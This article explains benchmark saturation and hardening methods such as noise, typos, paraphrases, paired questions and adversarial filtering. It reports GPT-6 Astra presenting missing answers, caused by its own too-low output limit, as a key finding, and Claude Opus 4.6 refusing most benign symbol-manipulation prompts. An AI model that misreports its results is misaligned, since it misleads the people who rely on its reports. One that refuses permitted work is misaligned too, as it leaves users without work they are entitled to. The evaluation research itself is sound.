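# Artificially hardened benchmarks and whether they predict real-world failures

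## What saturation is and what hardening changes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label or objects for a robot arm to pick up. Each system gets a score for its attempts, and the scores determine the ranking. Developers use the ranking to see whether a new training method has helped, and buyers use it to choose a product.

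Rankings like these have influenced the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces a 25-year slump in AI funding partly to a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the most advanced AI could not beat plain statistical methods. The article dates the recovery to 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. The 2012 result mattered because the network won by a wide margin.

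Leading systems now reach the top of new benchmarks so fast that such clear wins do not stay possible for long. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI describes these results as the most the tests can measure. Even an expensive benchmark does not last long. A speaker in *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, praises the science test GPQA for how long it lasted, which was about two years from when experts wrote and cross-checked its questions in late 2023 to when systems saturated it.

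A buyer can still conclude from a score of 99% that the system can do the benchmark's tasks. But the score is almost no help in choosing between two systems that both score 99%, and it leaves no room to measure improvement in the next system.

### When top scores stop separating systems

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best systems apart. The top scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. This ceiling is inferred from results and may be below 100% if some answers in the key are wrong. The definition does not depend on human performance, since systems can all outscore people and still differ measurably from one another.

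A benchmark has stagnated if the top scores are similar but well below the maximum. Five systems scoring around 30% might all lack some ability that later systems will have. The scoring might also be faulty. Akhtar and colleagues point to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks systems often fail have tests that reject working solutions. A plateau caused by faulty tests is weak evidence of how well the systems write code.

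To put a number on the crowding, the study compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, with the chance error in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly how much the gap would vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar items. The study sets m, the effective number of items, to the square root of the actual number. The index equals 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE.

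For a benchmark with 10,000 items, m is 100. If the best system scores 96% and the fifth 95%, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. The one-point gap is about a third of that, and the index is 0.89. In the study, values from 0.7 up to 0.9 count as high and values of 0.9 or above as very high, so this benchmark is near the top of the high band.

That result depends heavily on the square root. Counting all 10,000 items as independent evidence shrinks the standard error to 0.29 points. The same one-point gap is then 3.4 standard errors, well past the usual threshold of 1.96, and the index drops to about 0.00001. By that calculation, the benchmark already separates the two systems and doesn't need hardening. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and raw counts would let the largest ones dominate. Which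 calculation is more accurate for a given benchmark depends on how much its items overlap, since 10,000 questions from a handful of templates provide far fewer than 10,000 independent pieces of evidence.

The formula also has no separate term for the ceiling. On the same benchmark, scores of 30% and 29% give a higher index (0.98) than scores of 96% and 95% do (0.89), although the first case is plainly stagnation. Anyone using the index also has to look at the scores.

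Subject to those reservations, the survey suggests that crowding at the top is common. It covered 60 text benchmarks drawn from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and 29 of them had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but this modest trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test items secret made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks did this, too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Some of that association comes from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error.

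The figure of 29 is sensitive to the formula used. When the researchers replaced the square root of the item count with the full count, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order from most to least saturated, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of the study's five.

Saturation can also be good news. If a benchmark covers an ability properly and every leading system scores near the ceiling, then the systems have the ability, and the evaluator can retire the test. Saturation is a problem when systems with near-equal scores differ in ways that users would notice. An evaluator who suspects this can write a new benchmark, which takes expert time, or add more items to the old one. Making the old one harder often takes less effort than either.

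### Two ways to harden a benchmark

Hardening means changing an existing benchmark so that scores fall and again differ between systems. One family of methods changes the inputs. The evaluator perturbs them, for example by blurring a photograph, putting a typo in a question or adding noise to a robot's sensor readings, and usually intends to keep the correct answer or goal the same. Adding answer options to a multiple-choice test is also in this family.

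The other family leaves each item alone and changes which items count. In adversarial filtering, the evaluator keeps only, or mostly, the items that a chosen model, called the filter model, gets wrong. A mild form of this selection happens in ordinary upkeep, when evaluators drop items that a model passes and so keep the ones it fails. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe testing AI on their own organisation's office work. They dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

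Suppose hardening lowers the scores of the first and fifth systems in the example from 96% and 95% to 70% and 55%, with the number of items unchanged. The gap is now 15 points and the standard error is 6.8, so R is 2.2. The index falls from 0.89 to about 0.007, which means that, by this measure, the benchmark can again distinguish the two systems.

Hardening works here because the two systems' scores fell by different amounts. The standard error more than doubled, because chance error in a percentage is largest near 50%. If the scores had instead dropped to 70% and 69%, the index would have risen to 0.98, and the benchmark would have gone from saturated to stagnant. Selection has the further drawback of discarding items. If filtering left 1,000 of the 10,000 items, the same scores of 70% and 55% would give a standard error of 12 points and an index of 0.21, and the 15-point gap would no longer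 pass the 1.96 threshold.

The index doesn't depend on why one system's score fell further than another's. If an evaluator printed every question in mirror writing, systems that had seen a lot of it in training would keep their scores, the rest would score much lower, and the index would be excellent.

### Comparing two rankings

The purpose of hardening is to produce a new ranking of systems, so evaluators need a way to compare it with other rankings. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. A common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, completely reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

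A leaderboard from Mercor, a company that supplies evaluation tasks, scores five models on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, and on an extended set of Mercor's own. The extended set contains new tasks rather than perturbed or filtered versions of the old ones, but scores fell and the order of the models changed much as they might after hardening.

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extended set |
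|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Five models make ten pairs. Four pairs keep their order and six reverse, so tau is (4 − 6)/10, or −0.2. Fable 5 moved from last place to first, which accounts for four of the six reversals. Without it, four of the remaining six pairs keep their order and tau is 0.33.

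A low tau can be hard to interpret. Four of the models score within 1.5 points of one another on the original test, so their order there may be little more than chance. If so, we shouldn't expect the new ranking to match it. But Fable 5 trailed the next model by almost six points on the old tasks and led by more than two on the new ones, which looks more like a difference in what the two sets measure. A buyer can't tell from tau alone which ranking to trust.

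### Reliability and predictive validity

A ranking is reliable if the evaluator gets the same order after running the test again or drawing fresh items of the same kind. It has predictive validity if it forecasts some outcome outside the test, such as how often each system fails its users. A low saturation index is evidence only about reliability. The mirror-writing test, for example, could produce the same ranking every time and have no predictive validity for users who write normally. Reliability still matters, because a ranking that changes from one run to the next cannot forecast much.

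The gap between the two appears among the leading models. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to put many benchmarks on one scale by linking them through models tested on more than one. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. Hong and colleagues report that both models averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's own work, which Epoch graded against its standard for employees.

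A score of 65% in this scheme means the work satisfied 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The index therefore showed a difference between the two models that did not appear in their work. Newer models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks in November. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard.

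The October round had only 11 tasks with one attempt at each, so the equal averages have a wide margin of error and could hide a real difference. They also reflect one employer's idea of good work. The comparison is not evidence against using benchmarks to compare systems over a wider range of ability. Mantell and Stewart note that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, struggled even on the well-defined tasks, and the best of them trailed the leaders by 11 points on the cybersecurity version of the index. Evaluators harden a test to distinguish strong systems from each other, and a score can fail at that while still separating strong systems from weak ones.

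Part of the reason is that a single score combines different kinds of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an earlier set of index scores in which Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A buyer who wanted a model for programming would have chosen the wrong one from the overall score, if the software benchmarks predict real programming performance.

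Some failures also have no counterpart in a test of short, self-contained questions. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. This is a failure mode, a distinct way of failing with its own causes, frequency and harm. Blurring an exam-style benchmark's inputs or keeping only its hardest questions would not obviously make this failure appear.

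Realistic tasks narrow the gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness but don't close it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observes that models matched industry experts on GDPval soon after its release, while AI's economic effects remained muted. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they hold that high scores would not imply that AI can take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. A benchmark may therefore rank systems correctly but still poorly predict how often any of them will fail.

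Both kinds of forecast are open to doubt for a hardened benchmark. The evaluator has changed the inputs or the mix of items to spread out the scores, and the changed test may resemble deployment (use by real people or in the physical world) more or less closely than the old one did. Checking this takes evidence from outside the benchmark, ideally failure rates in a representative sample of cases, drawn at random from actual use regardless of difficulty. With such rates for several systems, a rank correlation can show whether the systems that do worse on the hardened test also fail more often in use. The question is under what conditions they do.

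## Adding noise, rewording questions and extending answer lists

A text benchmark is easy to alter. A short program can scramble letters, insert spaces or lengthen a list of answers, and a language model can reword the questions. These changes lower scores for different reasons, and only some produce text that a user might send.

### Garbling a passage at rising rates

In *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, Bradley (2025) hardens reading tests by replacing characters at random. Each item has a passage, a question about it and a list of possible answers. A program replaces each character in the passage with probability p and leaves the question and answers unchanged. Running the test at several values of p gives a score curve, s(p), where s(0) is the ordinary score and s(1) is the score when the passage is pure noise.

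Even moderate rates corrupt most five-letter words. About a third survive intact at p = 0.2 (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and only about 8% do at p = 0.4. The model has to answer from whatever it can reconstruct of the passage.

Pure noise does not reduce scores to chance. In early experiments with three options per question, the best model still got about 65% right, because many questions concern public facts and some wrong options are easy to eliminate. Bradley therefore selected questions that seemed to need the passage. He started with 10,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and used GPT-4o to add two wrong answers to each. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then answered without the passage, and Bradley kept the 1,027 questions that both got wrong.

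Twelve models took the resulting test. With clean passages, many of their scores were too close to tell apart, but by p = 0.3 the scores had largely separated. At p = 0.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and o1-preview second, while three smaller models tied for last.

The models' ranking depends on the rate, though. Up to p = 0.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the other models that lack extended reasoning, but at p = 0.6 they scored clearly lower than those models. Bradley attributes this to how the questions were selected. GPT-4o and one of the Gemini versions were the filter models, so the test consisted of questions that they get wrong without a passage, and at high rates almost none of the passage is left. The other Gemini version is similar enough to make the same mistakes. By p = 0.6, all but two of the twelve models scored well below the one in three expected from guessing,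 which suggests that most models share some of the filter models' errors.

Users don't send text like this. Bradley's program draws each replacement from all 256 values of a byte, so the noise includes symbols that no keyboard produces. Badly scanned documents are the nearest everyday equivalent, but their errors follow patterns, such as "rn" for "m". The score curve is evidence of how well a model handles missing information, but connecting that to failures in ordinary use would take further work.

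### Pairing questions and adding answer options

In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) tested two changes that leave the wording of each question intact. In the first, they gave models two multiple-choice questions at once and asked for both answers as a two-digit number. They used GPQA, a science test; WMDP-bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge; and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU, with ten answer options instead of four.

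Scores fell sharply when questions were asked in pairs, and smaller models lost more on WMDP-bio and MMLU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o mini got only a third as many questions right in pairs as it had singly. Scoring can explain part of such a drop. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, a model that gets 85% of single questions right will get about 72% of pairs right (0.85²), even if pairing doesn't confuse it. But the drops were still large when Ivanov and Volkov compared two ways of formatting the WMDP-bio pairs and scored each question individually.

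The models may have done worse on pairs because they had rarely seen the format. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired questions about chemical weapons, then retested them on the other benchmarks. Both models improved, but they still did significantly worse on pairs than on single questions. Putting four solved examples in the prompt made no significant difference. Even a partial improvement from fine-tuning is a problem for a hardened benchmark, because a developer can raise a model's ranking by training it on the format without making it any better at biology.

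The second change added city names to the answer lists of WMDP-bio. A question about which body cavity holds the pituitary gland might list Kyoto, Minsk and Lagos alongside the four original options. Going from 4 options to 10 cut scores by 9–13% of their original value, and going from 4 to 26 cut them by 11–17%.

The lower chance of guessing correctly explains only part of this drop. Suppose a model scores 85% with four options because it knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest. With ten options, blind guessing would still bring its score to 82%, a relative loss of 3.5%. The loss should be even smaller if the model understands the question well enough to rule out implausible options such as Kyoto. The longer list itself therefore seems to interfere with answers the model would otherwise get right.

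Ivanov and Volkov favour adding answer options because this lowers scores consistently, while the effect of pairing varies from model to model. That consistency is a drawback when the goal is to tell systems apart. If the 96% and 95% systems from the earlier example both lost 12% of their scores, the saturation index would rise from 0.89 to 0.97.

Combining both changes on MMLU produced a benchmark called Re-MMLU. On a small representative subset of it, smaller models scored below 10%, while large models' scores differed from their MMLU-Pro scores by less than five points on average. MMLU-Pro took expert effort and Re-MMLU was much cheaper to make, so it would be a useful substitute if the two tests measured the same thing, but similar scores don't establish that. A model could score 70% on both because it lacks 30% of the knowledge MMLU-Pro requires and mishandles 30% of the pairs in Re-MMLU.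 Ivanov and Volkov were surprised by the match and offer only a tentative explanation.

People do put two questions in one message, so pairing questions resembles some real use, and newer evidence suggests that strong models handle it better. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models lost accuracy as the number of problems grew, while the three proprietary ones held up better. Long lists of absurd options are much rarer in real use. The closest case is software that asks a model to sort messages into dozens of categories, but the wrong categories are usually plausible.

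### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, apply changes that are nearer to everyday text. They group them by the part of the prompt affected:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing common words such as "of", extra spaces, and words that run together or split in two.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
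- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrases come from GPT-4o, which changes the vocabulary, changes the sentence structure or rewrites freely.

A change counts as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes and flagged five, so 99.8% passed. The failures came from edits such as splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities.

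Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's verdicts agreed with theirs 94% of the time. That is good agreement, but it suggests the 99.8% may be too high. If GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, most of the disagreements must be examples where the experts saw a fault and GPT-5 flagged none. The true share of damaged questions among these four types could therefore be several per cent.

A few faulty paraphrases can be enough to reorder a leaderboard. *FormInv* (2026) audited a mathematics benchmark and found four among 129 groups of questions. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

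Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a version of a question correctly and 0 when it does not. Then:

Var(Y) = variance of the item averages + average variance within items

Item averages vary because some questions are harder than others. Variance within an item comes from the model getting the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the within-item variance divided by the total variance.

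Suppose a model answers four versions each of two questions. It gets every version of the first right and two versions of the second. Its overall average is 0.75, and the total variance is 0.1875. The question averages are 1 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.0625. The variance within each question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or about 0.67.

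Prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The share can be high even when wording affects few questions. A model that always gets 99% of questions right, and gets the remaining 1% right in half their versions, has a brittleness score of 0.5. Each version also ran only once, so ordinary randomness in a model's output counts as prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds, and note that a harsher set of perturbations would raise them.

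The study found that average performance fell by up to about 21%. Llama 3.1 8B had a drop of roughly that size, from 43.5% to 21.9%, on multiple-choice questions when the prompt had quotation marks at each end. With solved examples in the prompt, the same model fell from 33.1% to 10.7%, which is worse than guessing. The scoring program accepts only an answer inside a particular tag, so many of the responses probably had no answer it could read. That fault would also affect software built on the model, but it isn't the same as failing to work out the answer.

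The frontier models lost less from padding, but no less from errors in the words. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos and 6.5 to runs of extra spaces, but at most 0.4 to paraphrases. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to typos and up to 5.7 to paraphrases. When Claude was asked to reason step by step, its average loss on the three most damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

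Some results depended on the task as much as on the model. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run even when its logic was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, augmented prompts raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%.

How much accuracy is lost in real use depends on how noisy users' messages are. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and few people mistype every second word. Romanou and colleagues do not match this rate to typo counts from real messages. When they varied the number of typos for two large open-weight models, accuracy fell roughly steadily as typos increased. Typos at a realistic rate should therefore reduce accuracy less than the headline results suggest.

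The kinds of error matter as well as the rate. People hit neighbouring keys, swap letters and repeatedly misspell the same difficult words, and many of these errors appear in models' training data. A direct test would take questions that users had mistyped, correct them, and compare how much performance drops with the original errors and with simulated errors at the same rate. Copying and pasting often adds extra spaces and line breaks, so these are easier to defend as realistic than five quotation marks at each end of a prompt.

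### How a ranking can change and keep a high tau

In Brittlebench, a single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. By contrast, Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* reports a Kendall's tau above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions, so the order of the models barely changed.

Both can be true, because the 63% counts any change in the ranking, while tau measures how much it changed. Eight models make 28 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, 27 pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (27 − 1)/28, or 0.93. That ranking would be included in the 63%, but it still counts as preserved by Paul's measure.

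Brittlebench's own results include cases like this. The table gives average scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original | Typos | Free paraphrase | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 78.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 78.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
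| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 65.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 66.8% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 46.7% | 21.9% |
| Tau with original order | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Typos change the ranking only by putting Claude 0.4 points ahead of Qwen3 32B. With free paraphrases, only the two 70B Llama models swap ranks. Quotation marks change the ranking more. Qwen3 8B loses over 16 points and falls below both Qwen3 4B and GPT-5, which also swap ranks with each other.

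These averages hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues compared the rankings of the six open-weight models on each benchmark using Spearman's correlation, another rank correlation. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of six gives 0.94. The average correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. So the 63% includes more than trivial swaps, and Paul's result for paraphrases doesn't extend to padding.

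Paul's result itself also needs careful interpretation. Its total of 264,761 paraphrases exactly matches the number in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* by Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), so the result evidently uses their data. They had GPT-4o mini write five versions of nearly every question in six benchmarks and tested 34 models, whose average accuracy ranged from 24%, about the level of guessing, to 87%. On every benchmark, tau between the models' original ranking and their typical ranking on paraphrased questions was above 0.9.

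Most pairs of the 34 models are too far apart to trade places. If the top five finished in the opposite order and nothing else changed, only 10 of the 561 pairs would reverse, and tau would still be 0.96. A high tau across all 34 models is therefore weak evidence about the order of the top models.

The models' scores were less stable than their ranking. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrases than on the original questions, and only one did better. Models changed their answer at least once across the six wordings of a question in 15–30% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen some of the original questions in training, in which case scores fell partly because memorisation helped less on the paraphrases. Scores tended to fall for more models on older benchmarks, which fits this explanation, but the trend was not statistically significant.

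Of these operations, rewording is the most like what users do, since people phrase the same request in many ways. But a single model wrote these paraphrases to a fixed instruction, and Lunardi and colleagues plan to try user-written ones next. Romanou and colleagues suggest that machine paraphrases may be easier than the originals because they standardise the language. If so, a test that uses them would underestimate how often users' own phrasing causes failures.

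### Whether robustness comes with high scores

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness largely comes with ability. If so, a buyer would learn little from a perturbed version of a saturated benchmark beyond what the original score already showed. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. Each item ran in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of solved examples, three noise settings and two temperatures (a setting for randomness in the output). A model counted as robust on an item only if its answer was the same in all 24.

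Across the model–dataset pairs, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, where models label film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 95–97% and models gave the same answer in every configuration for 81–94% of reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust on a task as it saturates, and that they are ready for real use on older, easier tasks.

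They also compared the models with a chance baseline. A model with an independent 97% chance of success in each configuration would succeed in all 24 only 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). Real models did much better, but any model with fairly stable knowledge should beat this baseline. The 24 results are far from independent, because an easy review tends to be easy in every configuration.

The more serious difficulty is that the strong relationship behind the 92.4% figure owes much to differences between easy and hard datasets, with average accuracy ranging from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB. An evaluator with a saturated benchmark needs to compare models with nearly equal scores on the same test, and perturbation can reveal differences between them that the original scores do not. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, yet the larger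 model was robust on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. Paul reports two models that both score 100% but differ about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrase.

The study also covers only classification tasks and open-weight models that gave just a final answer. It makes a stronger case about progress over time, which mathematics tests are a good way to examine.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, became a common citation for the view that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. It made small changes to school mathematics problems, such as new numbers. Ivanov and Volkov cite losses of over 60% from adding simple clauses. Some of the smaller losses may be chance. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of three points, so it could differ by two or three points between one set of numbers and another even if the model were equally good at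 both. Testing more versions of each problem does little to reduce this uncertainty, because questions from the same template overlap.

Golikov and colleagues add that new numbers change the arithmetic, so a wrong answer might be a calculation error rather than a reasoning failure. Neither objection explains a loss of 60%.

Their own benchmark applies 13 reversible changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, while keeping the numbers and answers fixed. The changes include spelling every word backwards, interleaving two problems and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explains the rule for any change that needs decoding. On average, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the problems were harder than GSM-Symbolic's and the changes much stranger. The 2024 conclusion no longer fits the strongest models, much as Ashury-Tahan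 and colleagues would predict. Weaker models still struggled. Accuracy fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small open-weight model, though some such losses may be due to long responses, because any that ran past the token limit counted as wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost the same as Nemotron-7B, but for a different reason. It refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters treat scrambled text as an attempted attack. Users who write in ordinary sentences would rarely meet this failure, but those who paste in ciphers or encoded data might meet it often. A frontier model with a cautious filter and a small model that cannot decode the text can get similar hardened scores, so an evaluator has to read the responses to tell them apart.

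## Keeping the items that models get wrong

Adversarial filtering leaves every question as its author wrote it, so it avoids the unnatural text that perturbation often produces. But which questions stay depends on some model's answers, and the evaluator often wants to rank that model too. Bradley's reading test had this problem when its filter models fell behind other models at high noise rates.

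### How AFLite chooses items

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is more elaborate than keeping one model's errors. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then tested it on other benchmarks, including SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

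They wanted to remove questions with accidental clues. On SNLI, a version of the language model RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence still got 72% right, while guessing would get about a third. Certain words evidently go with certain answers. AFLite looks for such items without anyone having to name the clue:

1. Train the filter model on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that part aside.
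2. Use the filter model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, called its representation.
3. Train a simple classifier on a random subset of items to predict the answers from these numbers, and test it on the items outside the subset. Do this for many random subsets.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for that item divided by the total number of predictions for it.
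5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided that their scores reach a threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when too few items reach the threshold, or when the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

If 17 of 20 classifiers predict an item's answer correctly, its score is 0.85. With a threshold of 0.75, the item is a candidate for removal. The classifiers are too simple to do much reasoning, so a high score means that the answer is almost explicit in the filter model's representation.

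On SNLI, filtering in repeated rounds lowered RoBERTa's score more than filtering once. AFLite cut the score from 92.6% to 62.6%, while using a single model to remove the same number of items in one pass cut it to 72.1%. But Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the training data, so some of the drop may come from what the model learned rather than from a harder test. Randomly cutting the training data to the same size lowered RoBERTa's score by only about four points, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of training without easy examples.

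An item may also be predictable because it is easy. Human accuracy fell from 88% to 78% after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may discard easy items that contain no accidental clue.

### Writing items until the model fails

AFLite can only choose among existing items. The alternative is to have people write new ones that a model gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a benchmark built this way for the same kind of task as SNLI. Writers were given a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model predicted something else. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model gave each answer. They had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the answers, and only confirmed model errors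 went into the test sets.

The filter model was BERT in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa, a stronger model, in the other two. The table compares the filter models on each round and on MNLI, an ordinary test of the same task.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (filter for round 1) | 86.7% | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa (filter for round 2) | 90.9% | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
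| RoBERTa (filter for round 3) | 91.0% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |

RoBERTa beats BERT by about four points on MNLI but trails it by almost ten on round 2, where writers were trying to produce examples that RoBERTa would get wrong. Anyone who ranked the two models on that round alone would choose the weaker one. Each version of RoBERTa was also trained on examples from the earlier rounds, which helps explain its high scores on those rounds.

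*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method for reading comprehension. Its benchmark, AdversarialQA, has three sets of questions, which people wrote to fool BiDAF (an older model), BERT and RoBERTa respectively. The writer asks a question about a passage and highlights the answer. The question qualifies if the model's answer overlaps too little with the highlighted words.

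Writing new questions to fool a model changes a benchmark more than filtering existing ones does. A filtered set is always part of the original pool, but writers can find a trick that works and reuse it. The AdversarialQA questions involved more paraphrasing and combining of separate facts than ordinary ones. Questions that people wrote against stronger models were also harder for other people to answer.

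### Two equally good models

Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The evaluator keeps only the 100 questions that the first model got wrong, so the first model scores 0% on them by construction. Because the errors are independent, these questions are like a random sample for the second model, which scores 90%. The two models are equally good, yet they appear to be 90 points apart. Filtering with the second model instead would reverse their order.

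The same arithmetic can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. A model that gets only 60% of the full benchmark right, again with independent errors, would score 60% on the filtered set and easily beat the first model.

Real models share many errors, because some questions are hard for all of them and they learn from similar data. Let q be the probability that the second model fails a question that the filter model failed. The second model's score on the filtered set is 1 − q. With independent errors, q is 0.1, which gives the 90-point gap. If the second model fails half of the same questions, the gap is 50 points, and if it fails nine in ten, the gap is 10. With complete overlap, both models score 0%. The filter model never scores higher than the second model on this set.

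Overlap also affects how the other models compare. For example, a close relative of the filter model might share 80% of its errors, and an unrelated model might share 40%. If all three score 90% on the full benchmark, the relative scores 20% on the filtered set and the unrelated model scores 60%.

AFLite doesn't select on one model's final answers, so its filter model can score above zero on the remaining items. The results of Le Bras and colleagues are still consistent with a penalty for that model. On filtered SNLI, BERT trailed RoBERTa by 5.6 points when RoBERTa was the filter model and by 9.6 points when BERT was.

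### Eighteen filter models, four datasets

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the main controlled study of how filtering affects rankings. The study used each of 18 models both as a filter and as a model to be ranked. The models ranged in strength from a small version of BERT trained on only a million words to models from the DeBERTa family. The four datasets were SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

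The researchers changed AFLite to harden only the test. The simple classifiers learned only from the training data. In each round, the researchers removed every test item that enough classifiers got right, however many there were. They also trained the models they ranked separately from the copies they used for filtering, though each model and its copy shared a pretrained base, the general-purpose model that developers adapt to a task.

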